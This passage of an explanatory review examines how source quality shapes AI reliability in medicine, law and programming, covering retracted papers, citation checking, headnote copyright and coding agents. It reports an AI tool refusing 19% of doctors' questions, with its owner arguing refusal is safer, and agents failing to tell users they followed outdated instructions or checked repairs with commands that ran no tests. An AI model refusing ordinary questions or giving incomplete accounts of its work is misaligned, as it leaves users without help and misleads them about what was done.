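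When the models read the full text of articles that had not been retracted, only about 0.1% of their usable answers claimed a retraction. So they had learned something about the retractions, but could rarely recall it from a title and abstract. The reasons they gave for a retraction were also often wrong. In many of their incorrect answers, they said only that the text didn't mention a retraction, so a different prompt might have got better results.

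Tools that can search don't necessarily do better. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. They asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted the paper and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five requests correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

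When asked for an overview or a list of articles, the tools included between two and eight of the 15 retracted papers without a warning. A tool could also include fewer because its search missed them. The researchers asked every question twice, and the second answer changed the score for 3% of ChatGPT 4's questions and 25% of Consensus's, so a Consensus user who repeated a question could get a wrong answer after a correct one.

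*AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots 93 questions based on retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's low number may mean it didn't find the papers.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring research agents on how they handle retractions. The score is 1 minus the share of an agent's supporting citations that are retracted papers cited without a warning. An agent that cites 20 papers as support, including one retracted paper it doesn't flag, scores 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. Because retracted papers are rare in most subjects, nearly every agent would score well on ordinary questions. The score is more useful on contested topics or those with a history of fraud.

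### Do curated sources make medical tools reliable?

Some companies try to avoid these problems by building medical tools on selected sources. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI as drawing only on clinical sources. The publisher of *JAMA* also licenses its content to OpenEvidence. But three general models did better than both tools in a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

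Dennstädt's article *Medicine* describes the study by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. They used 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam (MedQA), 500 tasks from OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, and 100 questions that doctors had asked during their work. Twelve doctors rated the answers to the doctors' questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

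| System | Exam questions | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The doctors' safety ratings did not differ significantly between the systems. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports that reviewers flagged 52 errors in OpenEvidence's answers, compared with 8 to 21 for the general models. OpenEvidence's errors included omissions that could affect safety. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the doctors' questions. Its owner, Wolters Kluwer, replied that refusing a vague or risky question may be safer and that the study had mistaken answers that merely sound complete for good ones.

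OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, arguing that the general models had probably seen the public test questions during training and that HealthBench partly rewards style. It also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, claiming that it had turned down their request to use its software in a competing product. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that Eric Oermann, one of the study's authors, stood by the results and said the team had followed disclosure rules.

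The objection about public test questions is serious, and the journal's reviewers also raised it. The researchers responded by adding the 100 doctors' questions, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most convincing part of the study. But those questions came from doctors who were using a GPT model at the hospital, so they may be the kind that general models answer well.

A second study had the opposite result and the opposite weakness. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In blind comparisons, 149 doctors chose between OpenEvidence's answers and those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which all had web search. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 points on source quality.

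OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the doctors, although people outside the company wrote the study. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the survey. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14 points on HealthBench questions, which did not come from the company's users.

Together, the two studies suggest that curated, licensed content is not enough to make a medical tool reliable. They don't show that such content is useless, because the products also differ in their underlying models, instructions and search methods. A strong model with ordinary sources may do better than a weaker one with an excellent library. To find out what the library contributes, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it.

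A curated library also needs regular updating. Labenbacher and colleagues tested OpenEvidence separately on the retracted papers in its field. OpenEvidence did well when asked for an overview of a topic, but poorly when asked whether a paper had been retracted.

The versions in both comparisons may already be out of date. In September 2026, OpenEvidence released three new models and announced that another, Darwin, had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Three months earlier, when general models did better, the company had called MedQA and other public tests unreliable.

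## How does access to court decisions affect legal answers?

Lawyers depend on published sources as much as doctors do, and they must also cite them to a judge who may check. In the United States, court decisions are in the public domain, so anyone may copy them, but finding and reading them can still cost money.

### Why public decisions can be hard to reach

PACER, the federal courts' online system, charges by the page. Commercial databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis are much easier to search, but a single query can cost up to $100 (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?*). CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, is large but incomplete.

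Some of the gaps come from the way lawyers cite cases. The citation "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" refers to a decision that starts on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports. The relevant passage is on page 767, which lawyers call the pincite. The page numbers come from commercial publishers' volumes, so a free copy of the decision may not have them. Other decisions have only a number from a commercial database, such as "2006 WL 644442" from Westlaw. Searching CourtListener for that number may fail even if it has the decision.

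Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to appeal courts. They could not find 2,854 of them (10%). Most of these were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, so the share of decisions that are actually missing is probably lower.

A decision's text also doesn't show whether a later court or statute has overturned it. Publishers of commercial databases pay editors to track this, but CourtListener doesn't have this information. An agent that relies on CourtListener could quote a decision accurately and still give a rule that no longer applies, much as a medical tool can cite a retracted paper.

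Canada has a single free database, CanLII, which the country's law societies fund through a nonprofit. It covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American judges can't expect this of people without a subscription. But CanLII does not let AI agents use the site, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

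### Can agents check citations with free sources?

Liu and colleagues counted more than 1,000 court documents with invented citations, submitted by lawyers and people representing themselves. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which free databases are more likely to lack.

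The researchers built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to test whether agents can catch such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. They also added 300 statements by older models about what a court had decided, most of them wrong, and checked each one on Westlaw.

The benchmark covers five types of error: an invented citation, a citation that belongs to a different case from the one named, a wrong pincite, a quotation that differs from the original by a word or two, and a misstatement of what the court decided.

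The agents could search CourtListener and the web, read the decisions they found, and take up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows what share of the errors in the 390 test excerpts each of three agents found. Claude Code ran in its own software, while the other two used the researchers' system.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
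| Wrong case name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misstated decision | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors without tools, so search helped it considerably. Even with tools, about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms, which gave it the best overall score.

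### Real cases that look invented

The test excerpts include 132 genuine citations that the researchers left unchanged but CourtListener could not find. Flagging any of these was an error. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code about 11%. The weaker agents seem to have treated a failed search as proof that the case did not exist. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, flagged 46%, fewer than Gemini, so the problem doesn't depend only on a model's general ability.

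When CourtListener returned nothing, GPT-5 usually kept looking. For example, one brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, which CourtListener didn't have. GPT-5 then searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case, and correctly accepted the citation. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources in this way and left another 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the decision instead of its number, which can show that the case exists but not that the number is right.

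This kind of indirect check may become less safe because so many court filings now contain invented citations. An agent that trusts a citation because it appears in another court document could confirm an invented one.

False alarms can also do harm. Someone without a lawyer might drop a valid precedent because a free tool flagged it as fake, while a law firm could check it on Westlaw in a minute.

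### How much of the problem is access?

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to information limits citation checking however capable the model is. The false alarms on genuine citations support this, since an agent with Westlaw could have looked up most of those citations. Capability also matters, as the differences between agents with the same gaps in access show.

The researchers also blame missing page numbers for the poor results on pincites. In one case, GPT-5 confirmed two quotations from a Supreme Court decision but could not check the page, because CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. However, only 19.9% of the decisions the agents retrieved lacked page numbers or usable text. With the same tools, GPT-5 missed 47% of the wrong pincites and Gemini missed 81%. Unless the gaps were much more common among the altered citations, missing page numbers can explain only some of these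 failures.

Other failures had more to do with the agent. When the researchers analysed errors that GPT-5 had missed, it had run out of steps in 36.7% of cases. In another 30.6%, it had stopped too early, overlooked part of the text or given its answer in the wrong format. Gaps in the database may have contributed to GPT-5 running out of steps, since it often repeated searches that had already failed.

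The experiment varied whether a model had tools, but not which databases it could use. A direct test would run the same agents with and without a Westlaw subscription, as the study of weather articles did with a university login. None of the benchmark's errors involve a brief that relies on an overruled case, so it also can't measure how much less accurate agents are when they don't know which cases are still good law.

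### The same legal question in three cities

People in different places can get legal answers of different quality from the same model. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) compared answers for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The researchers started from practical problems that occur everywhere and asked how the law in each city deals with them. Comparing a model's knowledge of each city's statutes would not be fair, because the statutes differ in number, length and subject.

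The researchers took 100 questions from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and removed anything that tied them to a particular country. In one, a tenant still waiting for a deposit 45 days after the lease ended asks how long the landlord may keep it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered every question for each city, named the exact provision that applied and summarised it. Each model answered ten times, and the researchers scored only its most frequent answer.

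Two of the researchers, both lawyers, checked the summaries against the provisions. They called an error minor if the summary was mostly right, for example if the model cited the subsection next to the correct one.

| City | Answers with any error | Answers with a major error | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

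Curran and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on more text about California's laws, which apply to 39 million people, than about those of New South Wales, which apply to 8 million. This would fit the evidence that models recall facts better when more documents state them. The Sydney results offer some support. Errors appeared in 39% of the answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, and in all 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. On employment questions, which mostly fall under national law in Australia, the models did about as well for Sydney (41% with errors) as for Los Angeles (43%).

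But these models' training data isn't public, so Curran and colleagues could not test their explanation. Population alone doesn't explain the results, because England and Wales have more people than California, yet the models did worse on London. How each place organises its law may also matter. Four California codes account for more than half of the laws cited for Los Angeles, while the London answers draw on twice as many different laws. A model has fewer chances to pick the wrong law if most of the answers are in four codes. The tenancy result could have another cause, since several Australian states have their own Residential Tenancies Act and a model could easily confuse them.

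The study also provides little evidence about access to court decisions, because only 1.4% of the answers cited a case. Nearly all the rest cited statutes or regulations that the lawyers could find online. If public material explains the gap between the cities, the likely reason is the amount written about each law, since the laws themselves were open.

The more often a model repeated the same answer across its ten attempts, the less likely that answer was to contain an error. This result could help users wherever they live, because someone who asks a question several times and gets different answers has good reason to check them.

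### Legal research in India

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) found a much larger failure on a narrower test. Hemrajani gave five models and a lawyer with one year's experience the same consumer dispute, in which a customer had found an insect in a drink. Each had to summarise the case, draft a complaint, advise the client, find at least five relevant Indian decisions and write a judgment. Law students rated the results without knowing that one set came from a person.

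The best models matched or beat the lawyer on everything except finding court decisions. A manual check found that every case the models cited was either invented or irrelevant to the dispute. Even Gemini, the only one of the five with internet access, found no usable case.

Hemrajani suggests that Indian decisions are scarce in training data because fewer of them are publicly available in digital form. That could well be part of the reason the models failed, but the study did not give them the same task for another country. It also covered only one dispute and used models from early 2024 or before. GPT-3.5, one of the five, invented or mismatched about a quarter of its citations in Liu and colleagues' test with American law, so some of the failure was probably unrelated to India. The lawyer also had up to six hours for each task and access to a university's resources, whereas four of the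 models worked from memory.

A model can draft a complaint from the facts and a template in its instructions, but it can't work out the name of a real case by reasoning. Poor access to decisions should therefore harm answers most when a task requires the model to cite specific cases.

### Does a legal database solve the problem?

Legal publishers have long presented their databases as the remedy for invented cases. In a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tests tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, that search the companies' own databases before answering.

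Researchers asked AI legal research tools and GPT-4 more than 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The legal tools did better than GPT-4 but still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers correct, compared with 42% for Westlaw's research tool.

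In one error, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. LexisNexis also sells a service that flags overruled cases, but its AI tool either did not receive that information or did not use it. Magesh and colleagues note that search tools mostly look for similar wording, while the right authority also depends on the court, the place and the date. A model may also apply a rule that appeared often in its training data instead of the one in the document it was given.

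These tools are now old, and later tests show a smaller advantage for specialised products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal products, the ordinary version of ChatGPT for teams and a group of lawyers in July 2025, using 200 research questions supplied by American law firms. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who had written them. It reports that ChatGPT and the legal products were equally accurate, at 80%.

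The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average for authority, which measures whether an answer cites relevant, valid sources. ChatGPT beat them only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searched the open web while legal products often search only their own databases. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it often answered from memory and sometimes earned partial credit.

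Weaker sources are a problem in law even when the answer is right, because a court needs an authority it can check. But as in the medical comparisons, the lead may come from different underlying models rather than a better library. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis had a product in the published results. Companies chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication, which may have kept weak results out. At least one participant is a customer of Vals AI.

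Models can add unsupported claims even when everyone can read the law for free. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) studied eight systems that retrieve passages of law and answer from them. The systems combined four models with two search methods, one matching words and the other matching meaning. The 317 questions covered two openly available laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code.

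Depending on the system and the law, 8% to 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the source did not support. Most of these answers had only one such claim. No search method was consistently better. On the GDPR, switching from word matching to meaning matching raised the share of answers with unsupported claims from 20% to 36% for GPT-5 but lowered it from 31% to 20% for GPT-4.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. The study's stricter measure counts only claims that contradict the source, so it should never exceed the broader one, but it does for several systems. The general result held up on 142 new questions from a legal expert, where the rates ranged from 4% to 42%. Questions with a false assumption were often the hardest. For example, the GDPR doesn't require companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but when asked how it does, many systems tried to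 explain the requirement instead of rejecting it.

### Who may use the summaries?

The companies that publish court decisions also own the notes their editors add. On 29 September 2026, an American appeals court ruled that a competitor had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright by using such notes to develop an AI search tool.

Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a decision. Westlaw indexes each headnote by legal topic and links it to the passage it summarises. *Headnote Wars in the AI Space* (Crouch, 2025) explains that the startup Ross Intelligence wanted a tool that could answer plain-English questions with passages from court decisions. Headnotes are useful for training such a tool because they connect a legal point to the passage that states it.

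Thomson Reuters refused to sell Ross a licence. Ross then commissioned about 25,000 memos from another company, which used the headnotes to prepare them, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. In February 2025, a district court found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reports.

The appeals court agreed, and Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. The court also rejected Ross's defense of fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, because Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. This was the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to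 Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

The main objection concerns how closely a headnote follows the decision. Under a doctrine called merger, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. An editor summarizing a legal rule in one sentence may have little choice of words. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got this doctrine wrong and weakened fair use.

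The ruling leaves court decisions free for anyone to use. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* recounts Thomson Reuters's argument that Ross could have built its product from the decisions it already had. No one knows whether a tool built that way would have given worse answers, because the case did not require anyone to test it. A competitor that wants similar summaries now has to write its own or get a licence from Thomson Reuters, which has already refused one.

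## When can an agent make up for weak sources while it works?

An agent that has learned little about a subject, or learned it wrongly, can sometimes find out what works by trying it. This is easiest in programming, where it can run its code.

### Programming in languages with little public code

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested how agents cope with few examples to learn from. Six agents tried the same 80 problems in each of four deliberately strange languages: Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare. Brainfuck has only eight symbols, which move numbers around a long row of memory cells, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. A large collection of public code has about 100,000 Python files for every Brainfuck file, and the other three languages are even rarer.

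The problems were simple, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list, and models solve nearly all of them in Python. Each agent had a short reference card for the language and could run its programs without limit. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and it solved a problem if one of them passed all six hidden tests.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
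|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python, the same agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6%, although that benchmark's flawed tests may lower the best scores. A shortage of public code therefore seems to hurt some agents badly and others hardly at all. The shortage can't be the only difficulty, because every agent did better at Whitespace than at Brainfuck, even though Whitespace is about ten times rarer.

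The two best agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand. When Opus 4.6 had to add two whole numbers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that kept track of what each memory cell contained. The generator produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed.

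When the researchers forbade generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. To enforce the ban, they also took away the agents' command line, which may explain part of the drop. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the familiar language didn't have to be Python. In effect, the agents made up for the lack of public Brainfuck code with what they had learned from more common languages.

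Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass this method on to three weaker agents. Written advice condensed from Opus 4.6's work hardly helped. When they added working helper code that contained no solutions to the problems, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

Haiku 4.5 also stayed near the bottom whether it could run its code three times per problem or without limit. Running its code can show an agent that its program is wrong, but the agent still has to work out how to fix it.

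### How many errors can checking remove?

A simple calculation shows why an agent with poor sources can end up more accurate than one with good sources. Suppose an agent makes an error in a share e of its tasks, and its checks catch a share c of those errors, which it then fixes. The share of tasks that still contain an error is:

e(1 − c)

These numbers are invented for illustration. An agent with poor sources gets 20% of its tasks wrong, but its tests catch 90% of the errors, so 2% of its tasks are still wrong (0.20 × 0.10). An agent with better sources gets 8% wrong, but its checks catch 10% of the errors, so 7.2% are still wrong (0.08 × 0.90).

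The formula assumes that the agent can fix every error it catches, which Haiku 4.5 could not do in Brainfuck. If an agent fixes only a share r of the errors it catches, the remaining errors are e(1 − cr). If r is one half, the agent with poor sources still has errors in 11% of its tasks instead of 2%. It would have caught most of these, so it could report them to the user.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, such as genuine court decisions that an agent flags as invented. It treats e and c as separate, although a weak source can affect both if the agent repeats the same mistake in its own tests. Checks help most when they come from outside the agent, such as from a language's interpreter or tests written by another programmer.

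### Faults that tests miss

Tests catch a fault only if it changes something they check. *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2026) describes a request for a web program that runs whatever command a visitor sends. GPT-4 wrote one that works, so it would pass an ordinary test. But anyone who can reach the page could use it to read or delete files on the server. Many of the faulty snippets and settings that people copy, such as the empty TrustManager and tcp_tw_recycle, would probably pass an ordinary test too.

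*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on feature requests from real software projects in which an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Ordinary tests would have accepted most of the insecure programs, so the agent had no reason to revise them.

### Supplying warnings from Stack Overflow

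If tests don't reveal a fault, an agent may still recognise it after reading about it. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn built SOSecure, a tool that looks for warnings after a model has written its code. They collected Stack Overflow answers that mention security problems in their text or comments, and kept those with at least one upvote on the answer or a comment. SOSecure searches this collection for snippets that share words with the model's code. It gives the model the five closest answers with their comments, and the model can then revise its code or leave it unchanged.

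SOSecure gives the model the warnings that people often leave out when they copy a snippet from Stack Overflow. These warnings can help the model remove faults that the site helped spread.

The researchers tested SOSecure with GPT-4 on three sets of programs in which static analysers had flagged vulnerabilities. After revision, the analysers no longer flagged 71.7%, 91.3% and 96.7% of those vulnerabilities. The highest figure is for 240 Python programs from real conversations with chatbots. On those programs, GPT-4 removed only 41.2% of the flagged vulnerabilities when asked to revise its code without the discussions, and 45.8% when told the type of vulnerability. So the discussions seem to have helped by explaining the problem as well as pointing it out.

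These rates probably overstate how much safer the programs became. The same analysers selected the programs and scored the revisions, so the revised programs could contain old or new faults that the analysers can't detect. Neither of the study's two measures covers whether the revised program still works.

The web program that runs visitors' commands illustrates the first problem. SOSecure found a discussion with a warning against shell=True, a setting that passes the whole command to the shell, and the model rewrote the program without it. That removes a known danger, but the program may still be unsafe, depending on which commands it accepts. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may already have learned more of these warnings in training.

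### Why good advice may not be enough

Agents don't always use correct advice when they have it. Guo and colleagues tested whether three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, avoid a vulnerability after fixing it once. All three ran on the same open model, Qwen3.6. The researchers started with 14 tasks on which every agent had written working but insecure code, and showed each agent the security tests it had failed. The agents then fixed the code in 85.7% of cases, so they could usually write a secure version.

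In a new session, the agents worked on another task prone to the same type of vulnerability. They introduced it in 26.7% of runs, almost as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (27.5%). A new session starts without the previous conversation, and none of the agents had saved the lesson without being told to.

Asking the agents to write a note helped, but mostly on variants of the problem they had already fixed. On those, the vulnerability appeared in about 14% of runs instead of 36.7%. On different problems with the same type of vulnerability, the rate fell from 18.3% to 13.9%, which could be due to chance. Nearly half of the notes described the functions or data fields of the original task instead of a general lesson.

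The researchers also gave the agents advice published by OWASP, a software security organisation. This part of the study did not involve an earlier fix.

| Advice given to the agent | Runs with the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
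| Advice written for the task itself | 6.9% |

Only the last two kinds of advice made a clear difference. OWASP's principles are free to read, and one of them directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 later tasks. So for most of these tasks, the agent had the advice it needed, but that advice was too general to apply. Task-specific advice worked much better, but someone has to know about the danger before they can write it.

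The paper's method, PRECEPT, tries to write advice between these extremes automatically. It starts with published principles and rewrites them based on where an agent fails. The rewritten principles specify which kind of code they cover, what to check and what the program must still allow. PRECEPT keeps a change only if it appears to help in new runs without breaking much working code. With the resulting library of principles, agents introduced the vulnerability in 11.5% of runs.

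With the library, 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working programs were secure on 129 other short tasks that PRECEPT had not used for learning, compared with 79.7% to 81.9% without it. Only about half of all programs worked, with or without the library.

Principles in the library sometimes caused errors. One principle was to fill in text templates with a particular Python function. On web templates that use double braces, the function produced greetings such as "Hello, {Alice}!" and the programs failed their tests.

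PRECEPT did not measurably help on 48 feature requests from real software projects. Codex wrote working, secure code in 6.9% of runs both without any library of principles and with the one learned from similar projects. The test was too small to detect a modest benefit, but the researchers found plausible reasons for the result. In about half of the insecure programs they examined, the agent needed to know how that particular project handles security, which general principles don't cover. The agents also used tools a median of 108 times, compared with 9 on the short tasks, and made most of their edits long after they had last read a principle.

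### When the instructions are out of date

Project-specific advice can go out of date as the project changes. Many software projects have an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read at the start of every session. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects.

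For their own experiment, they found three projects whose files still had a line giving the old location of code or tests that had moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each worked on 22 bugs from these projects several times, with the outdated line, a corrected line or no line, for a total of 732 runs.

One of the outdated lines was a command for running tests that pointed to the test folder's old location. The agents used that location in 78 of 80 runs. The command failed without running any tests, but the agents had passed its output through a second program to shorten it, and the shell reported success because that program worked. In 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated line, Sonnet 5.5 first checked its repair with a command that ran no tests. This happened in none of the 40 runs with the corrected line.

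Sonnet 5.5 still fixed the bug in all 40 runs, and Haiku 5.5 fixed it in 39 of 40. The output showed that the folder was missing, and the agents usually found the right tests within a few steps. This took Sonnet 5.5 about two extra steps per run. Deleting the line saved it no effort, because it then had to work out for itself how to run the tests.

The other two outdated lines mattered less. The agents followed the instruction to add a component to the old folder in 55 of 80 runs, mostly when the bug report was vague. In the third project, they never used the outdated code location, and none of the tasks required that file. With only three cases and two models, the experiment can't show how often outdated instructions cause trouble, but it suggests that an outdated line matters more if most tasks depend on it.

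Agents didn't correct an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. They used an outdated location in 133 runs, but mentioned it in the final report to the user in only 21 of those. Many programmers likewise don't report the faulty Stack Overflow snippets they run into.

The agents could recover because the missing folder contradicted the instructions. They may do worse when an outdated instruction causes no error. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which instruction files specified a different coding style from the one already in the project. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of the scored choices. Code in either style can run, so testing would not have shown which style was current.

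### Mistakes that agents don't notice

An agent's own earlier work can also become a faulty source. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using 280 chains of 20 programming requests taken from the histories of 140 public Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked its work, but the agent never saw the results.

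Ten agents completed an average of 95% of single requests when they started from the developers' own code. They completed only 51% of the chains of 20 requests, where a chain counted as complete if the final program passed all the tests. Much of this drop is expected from the length of the chains. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of success on each request, it would get all 20 right in about 36% of chains (0.95²⁰). The actual figure is higher partly because it includes chains in which the agent repaired an earlier fault before the end.

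Comparing attempts at the same requests gives better evidence that unnoticed mistakes do harm. Three models attempted a request after a mistake in the previous one, then attempted it again starting from the developers' correct code.

| Model | Failed after an unnoticed mistake | Failed from correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

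The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Who had written the earlier code mattered much less. If that code had passed its tests, agents did only about one percentage point worse building on their own work than on the developers'.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing result was little evidence that the work was right. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. These figures show that the errors left at submission were mostly ones the agents' tests could not detect. They don't give the catch share c in the formula above, because the agents could already have fixed the errors their tests caught.

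Cuadron and Gupta explain that agents test what they wrote instead of what the user asked for. The most common type of first failure in a chain was breaking a feature that already worked. Usually the agent had built that feature itself, in an earlier conversation it could no longer see.

Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. A model wrote the requests based on the developers' tests, and another model later classified 795 of 4,787 failures (17%) as caused by hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it, though no person checked these labels.

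An agent's review of the finished code was a poor substitute for the hidden tests. Half of the programs reviewed were correct, and across ten models, reviewers judged correctly 53% of the time. Seven models accepted at least 77% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Outside feedback helped more, even when it contained no detail. Telling agents that verification had failed and allowing one repair attempt after each failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The repairs sometimes broke other features, and many mistakes remained because the agents still didn't know what was wrong. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, telling agents once which tests had failed led to about as many repairs as telling them three times that verification had failed.

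## Do differences between fields come from their public material?

Programming has plentiful open code and quick tests, so if agents are more reliable at it than at medicine or law, either could be the reason. Most published comparisons also don't measure the fields on the same scale.

### Recall in six fields

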